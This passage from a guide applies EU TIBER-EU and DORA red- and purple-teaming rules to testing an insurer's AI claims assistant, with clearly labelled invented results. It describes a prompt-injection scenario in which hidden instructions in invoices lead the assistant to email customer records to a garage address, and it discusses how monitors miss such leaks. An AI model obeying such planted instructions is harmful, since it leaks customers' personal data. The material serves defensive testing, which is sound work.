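The most developed model for starting covertly and sharing later comes from EU financial regulation. TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming) is the ECB's framework for testing a financial firm's live systems with attacks that imitate real criminals or hostile states. National authorities choose whether to adopt it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which makes threat-led tests compulsory for selected firms, has similar requirements because the Commission based DORA's technical standards on TIBER-EU. The ECB updated the framework in January 2025 to match DORA. According to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework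 to align with DORA RTS*, the update made purple teaming mandatory and renamed the "white team" the "control team".

| Role | Under the EU rules | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Manages the test, its risks and its secrecy | The two emergency contacts, a manager who sees incident reports and the chief operating officer |
| Red team | Attacks within an approved plan | The testing firm's three testers |
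| Blue team | Defends the firm without knowing of the test | Staff who read alerts and run the safeguards |
| Threat intelligence provider | Studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios; always an outside firm | None; the planner's scenarios serve instead |
| Test managers | Oversee the test for the public authority | None; an internal auditor could check the main decisions |

The control team has the widest powers. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), it may pause or end the test if it fears damage to a system. It can also give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, when they cannot get further unaided. The testers must report every leg-up, since a real attacker would have needed more time or skill to get that far. Switching off the insurer's input filter (C1) so that a hostile invoice reaches the model is also a leg-up.

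The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the control team as small as possible and independent of both the attackers and the defenders. The team has to learn quickly what the defenders are doing, but because the defenders' response is part of the test, the team should interrupt it only to prevent harm to the business or the inappropriate involvement of outsiders.

Test managers are a check on the control team. They validate its membership and, with the control team's lead, approve changes to the attack plan. If the firm breaks the mandatory requirements, the test managers can invalidate the test, and the firm gets no attestation (the official confirmation that it carried out the test properly). The firm's defences don't get a pass or fail mark, which makes it easier for defenders to admit what they missed. The insurer would do well to copy this.

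### Phases and deadlines

| Phase | Main work | Duration or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Set up the control team, define the scope and choose the testers | Scope document within six months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | Study likely attackers and choose at least three scenarios | Typically about four weeks |
| Active red teaming | Attack live systems covertly | At least 12 weeks |
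| Joint review | Write both teams' reports, replay the attack and hold the purple-team exercise | Red team's report within 4 weeks of the attack's end; the rest within 10 |
| Summary and repair plan | Report the findings and plan the repairs | Within eight weeks of the authority confirming that both reports are complete |

The ECB's indicative figures total 60 to 63 weeks for the whole process, and the control team's lead alone would work roughly 410 to 950 hours in that time.

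The Commission requires both a replay and a separate purple-team exercise. In the replay, the two teams go through what each did. In the purple-team exercise, they examine weaknesses found in the test and, where relevant, questions the attack left open. They choose the topics jointly.

The ECB suggests doing some of this work through tabletop discussions, which can include senior managers and explore the consequences of an attack. The insurer could spend an hour discussing with its lawyers and data protection officer what it would tell customers and garages after a real S3 leak.

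### When the defenders discover a covert test

If the defenders discover a covert test, the control team must propose a way to continue it in secret before it can become a purple-team exercise. The test managers have to validate that proposal. The ECB suggests a cover story, such as a local penetration test, or a pause until the defenders relax. It warns that testers often make the mistake of resuming with methods the defenders have already detected.

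The Commission allows "limited purple teaming" in exceptional circumstances that threaten data, assets or important services. It must be a last resort, when the test cannot otherwise continue, and the authority must approve it first. The time spent on it then counts towards the 12-week minimum. The ECB's examples of such circumstances include a test whose secrecy cannot be restored, a real attack during the test, and defenders who are about to cause serious disruption or have already called the police.

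These conditions prevent a firm from abandoning secrecy as soon as the test becomes awkward. The insurer can use a simpler rule. If somebody discovers the exercise and agrees to keep quiet, the covert part continues without that person. If the person does not agree, the control team announces the exercise, and the report separates the covert results from the open ones.

### Whether the rules reach AI applications

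The Commission's regulation does not mention AI, but it applies to the systems that support a firm's critical or important functions, broadly those whose disruption would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Paying claims could well be such a function, but an assistant limited to €500 refunds may be too minor a part of it to become a target. Testers could still go through the assistant to reach a target, because TIBER-EU allows them to use any part of the firm's technology to do so.

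Few insurers have to take these tests. The standard criteria require gross written premiums above €1.5 billion and technical provisions (money set aside for future claims) above €10 billion. The insurer must also exceed a higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums. A further condition on total assets refers only to companies that sell life insurance, alone or with other policies, so the standard criteria, read literally, exclude a pure motor insurer. However, authorities can select other financial firms because of their importance and technology risks, and can exempt firms that meet the criteria.

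The insurer's two-week exercise on a staging copy would not count as a DORA test, which must last longer and attack live systems. DORA testers must report which objectives, called "flags", they reached, but the Commission doesn't require them to repeat an attack or report its success rate. An AI test needs both because a model's answers vary.

### Who defends an AI application

A conventional blue team includes security analysts, helpdesk staff and incident managers. They may see an email leave the claims assistant without knowing why the model sent it. For an AI application, the blue team also needs people who can explain and change the model's behaviour.

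| Owner | What they can explain | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter (C1) | Why an invoice reached the model | The filter's rules and threshold |
| System instructions | What the developers told the assistant to do | The instructions |
| Retrieval data | Which policy text the model read and who edited it | The documents and editing rights |
| Abuse monitoring (C5) | Which tool calls raised an alert | Alert rules and who receives the alerts |
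| Tools and access rights | Which records and recipients the assistant could reach | Permissions and limits |

Majumdar and colleagues recommend that a dedicated blue team work with the red team from development until the system's retirement. A small insurer that can't keep five specialists on standby for an attack can name a contact for each row and include those people in the replay. During the covert part, only the staff who normally handle alerts need to be on duty.

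The model provider may also have staff who look for abuse. If they know about the test, their failure to react doesn't show how they would handle a real attack. If they don't know, they may suspend the account. The insurer needs the provider's consent anyway, so it should leave the provider's monitoring out of the results and ask separately what warnings customers receive.

### Logs and privacy

The blue team can reconstruct an attack only if the logs connect the text the model read with what its tools did. For each attempt, the log should hold the time, a session number, the prompt, the retrieved passages, the model's output, every tool call with its details, and the decision of each control. The clocks used to timestamp the logs must agree, because a five-minute error could make a late alert appear to meet a five-minute target.

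Full logs are acceptable in the staging copy, where the customers are invented. In live use, the same logs would hold claimants' letters, bank details and perhaps medical information. Under the GDPR, the insurer must collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. It could store live prompts separately, let few people open them and delete them after, say, 30 days. The tool log could use codes instead of customers' names, although coded records are still personal data if the insurer can link them back to a person.

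If these privacy limits stop C5 from reading the full text of prompts in the live system, a new C5 rule that searches that text will work in the test but fail in live use. During the covert part, the defenders should therefore work with only the information that the live logs would give them. They can use the full staging logs in the replay.

Response times are also personal data if the insurer can link them to particular employees. The report can give times for a shift without naming anyone. The insurer should check before the exercise whether it must inform or consult staff representatives.

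### Who decides what

Purple teaming brings together people with different interests. Testers may want credit for serious findings, developers may want to close them, and the product's manager may want to keep the assistant running. The plan should settle who has the final word before disagreements arise.

| Decision | Who makes it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Release payload samples to the blue team | Control team's lead, through the custodian | Only developers who need the exact text receive it; held-back tests stay sealed |
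| Change a control during the exercise | Control team's lead, on the control owner's proposal | The team records the time and counts later attempts separately |
| Restrict or repair the live assistant urgently | Chief operating officer or the named deputy | The decision doesn't wait for the exercise to end |
| Rate a disputed finding | Head of risk, within two working days | The report shows both teams' original ratings |
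| Accept residual risk | Chief operating officer | A signed statement gives the reason and an expiry date |
| Declare a fix complete | Control team's lead | Somebody who did not build the fix has retested it |

A change during an exercise can spoil the results. If C5's owner adds a rule at 11:00 and the team combines the whole day's figures, the detection rate describes neither version of C5. The team should normally wait until the planned attempts are over to make changes, but TIBER-EU allows the control team to start repairing critical weaknesses during the attack, in close consultation with the test manager.

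The EU's procedure for disputed findings is worth copying in part. The blue team must assess the testers' findings in its own report and give its own explanation of why the attacks succeeded, which puts any disagreement in writing. The firm's summary must then state how serious each finding is, but the Commission doesn't specify who settles a dispute. The insurer's head of risk is a reasonable choice because they neither built nor attacked the assistant.

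The EU rules are weaker on what happens after the repair. For each finding, the firm's plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair with its priority and expected completion, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The Commission doesn't require a retest before the authority issues its attestation, which covers how the firm conducted the test, not whether the repairs worked. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to verify that fixes don't introduce new problems, and argue that red teaming without such follow-up becomes a performance.

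### Fixes that work only on known attacks

If C1's developers change the filter until it blocks every invoice the custodian has released to them, they may have found a general sign of hidden instructions or only a phrase those invoices share. The developers could honestly believe they had solved the problem.

Sinha and colleagues point out that many AI weaknesses have no known complete fix. They recommend treating such a weakness as a class and recording each attack as a separate vulnerability within it. For the insurer, "hidden instructions in invoices" would stay on the risk list with a named owner, even after the developers blocked every invoice the testers wrote. Closing individual entries shows the developers' progress but doesn't remove the class.

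The remedy is to hold back some attacks for the retest. If the attacks are 30 invoices in six groups of five near-copies and the team holds back ten at random, almost every held-back invoice will have a near-copy among the other 20. The team should hold back two whole groups instead.

A test is no longer held back once the developers can read it. Because the defenders run the logs, the developers can read nearly every attack used in the exercise, even if the custodian hasn't released the file. The held-back tests should therefore be tests that nobody has run on the system. After the retest, the developers should get only the number of failures until the control team decides whether they need another round. Once the developers have seen the details, any further round should use new tests.

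As with C1, the retest must include ordinary work, or C5 could pass by raising an alert for every email.

### A one-day exercise on S3

Suppose the insurer holds its purple-team exercise on Tuesday 3 November, before alerts from the other tests reveal to the defenders that something is happening. *All the results below are invented.*

The exercise tests detection, so a script takes the model's place and the testers don't have to wait for the model to obey a hostile invoice. The script looks up an invented customer and emails the record to a permitted garage address, which leads to a mailbox the insurer owns. The testers have prepared eight groups of five such leaks and drawn lots to choose four groups for the day, keeping the other four sealed.

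Between 09:00 and 12:00, the script makes the 20 leaks in four waves, mixed with 400 ordinary claims. C5's alerts go to the defenders' normal queue and look as if they came from the live assistant. A member of the control team therefore sits beside the person who could switch off the live assistant and makes sure any block applies only to the staging copy. The defenders have until 13:00 to respond.

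The insurer measures time to alert from the first leak in a wave to the first alert, and time to containment from the first leak until the assistant can no longer email that garage.

| Wave | Leaks | Leaks that raised an alert | Time to alert | Leaks that staff recognised | Time to containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 minutes | 4 | 52 minutes |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 minutes | 2 | 75 minutes |
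| 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 minutes | 0 | Never |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | No alert | 0 | Never |

C5 detected 8 of the 20 leaks, or 40%. Its alert times look good, but they leave out the 12 leaks it missed. C5 could appear faster simply by missing the difficult leaks, so the report should give the share detected alongside every average time.

C5 also raised 12 false alarms, one for every 33 ordinary claims. These made up 60% of its 20 alerts, which may explain why staff dismissed two of the real ones. The share of false alerts would be much higher in live use, because real leaks should be far rarer than one claim in 21.

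At 13:00, the control team tells the defenders about the exercise, and both teams replay the morning's events with their logs side by side. They trace each leak to the failure that allowed it.

| Failure | Leaks |
|---|---|
| No usable log entry | 3 |
| Logged, but no alert | 9 |
| Alert misjudged | 2 |
| Response didn't work | 0 |
| Response came too late | 6 |

All five emails in each wave went out within 20 minutes, so even the two successful blocks protected no records. Faster responses from staff would help only a little. The teams agree that the log must record every recipient, that C5 needs a rule for customer details in email to garages, and that the assistant should hold any email that triggers the rule until a person releases it. Until the repair is ready, the chief operating officer could require approval for every email the live assistant sends to a garage.

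### The retest

The developers finish on 11 November, and the testers return the next day, which is still within the authorised dates. A later retest would need a new authorisation and fresh replies from the suppliers. The testers repeat the 20 known leaks, open the 20 sealed ones and add 400 new ordinary claims. *These results are also invented.*

| Measure | 3 November | Known leaks, 12 November | Held-back leaks, 12 November |
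|---|---|---|---|
| Share detected | 8 of 20 (40%) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Median time to alert, detected leaks only | 4 minutes | Under 1 minute | Under 1 minute |
| Containment | Two waves, after the records had gone | 19 emails held | 12 emails held |
| False alarms on ordinary claims | 12 of 400 (3%) | 20 of 400 (5%) for the whole retest | Same 400 claims |

Without the sealed leaks, the insurer would have reported that detection rose from 40% to 95%. On unseen leaks, detection reached only 60%, and even that improvement could be due to chance. If the repair had no effect, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in three, even if every attempt were independent.

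Suppose the plan required C5 to detect at least 90% of unseen leaks. The control team's lead can't declare the fix complete, because detecting 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 81%. The insurer also sealed too few leaks to prove success. Even 20 detections out of 20 would have supported only a rate above 86%, and showing a rate above 90% would have taken at least 29 detections without a miss.

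The automatic hold is still an improvement because it stopped 12 emails that might otherwise have exposed a record, although it also delayed 20 legitimate ones. The chief operating officer can keep human approval for email to garages, pay for another repair or accept the remaining risk. Accepting it would mean signing a statement that C5 missed 8 of 20 unseen leaks and that nothing else would have stopped them, which is much harder to sign than a bare "medium risk".

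The containment figures also need a caveat. The defenders knew about the retest, so the time they took to review the held emails would be a best case. The alerts should be unaffected because software generates them.

### Evidence that purple teaming improves defence

The published support for purple teaming relies more on experience than on measurement. The ECB drew on many earlier tests for its guidance and expects a purple-team exercise to improve detection and repair planning. The Commission also cites experience with TIBER-EU. But neither the ECB's guidance nor the Commission's regulation gives the number of attacks firms detected before and after an exercise. Majumdar and colleagues argue for closer work between attackers and defenders but don't measure its effect either.

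The effect of purple teaming would be difficult to measure. The ECB regards three years as the normal interval between TIBER-EU tests, and by the next test a firm may have new systems, new staff and different scenarios, any of which could explain a better result. Authorities may share anonymised findings through the ECB's knowledge centre, which could reveal common weaknesses but wouldn't show that purple teaming reduced them. The tested firms also tend to be large and technically mature, so the lessons may not transfer to a small insurer.

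Purple-team exercises are still worth running for a good practical reason. In the invented exercise, the replay separated three logging faults from nine missing alerts, which a red team working alone could not have done. Whether this better understanding improves defence depends on the repairs, and any improvement may not last.

The insurer could collect some evidence of its own. In February 2027, with a new authorisation, it could run another 30 unseen leaks without warning the defenders and compare the detection rate with November's 60%. It could also give the owners of one control only a written report, have the owners of another work directly with the testers, and compare how well the two repairs handle held-back attacks. With only two controls, this second comparison would be weak evidence, because one control may be easier to fix.
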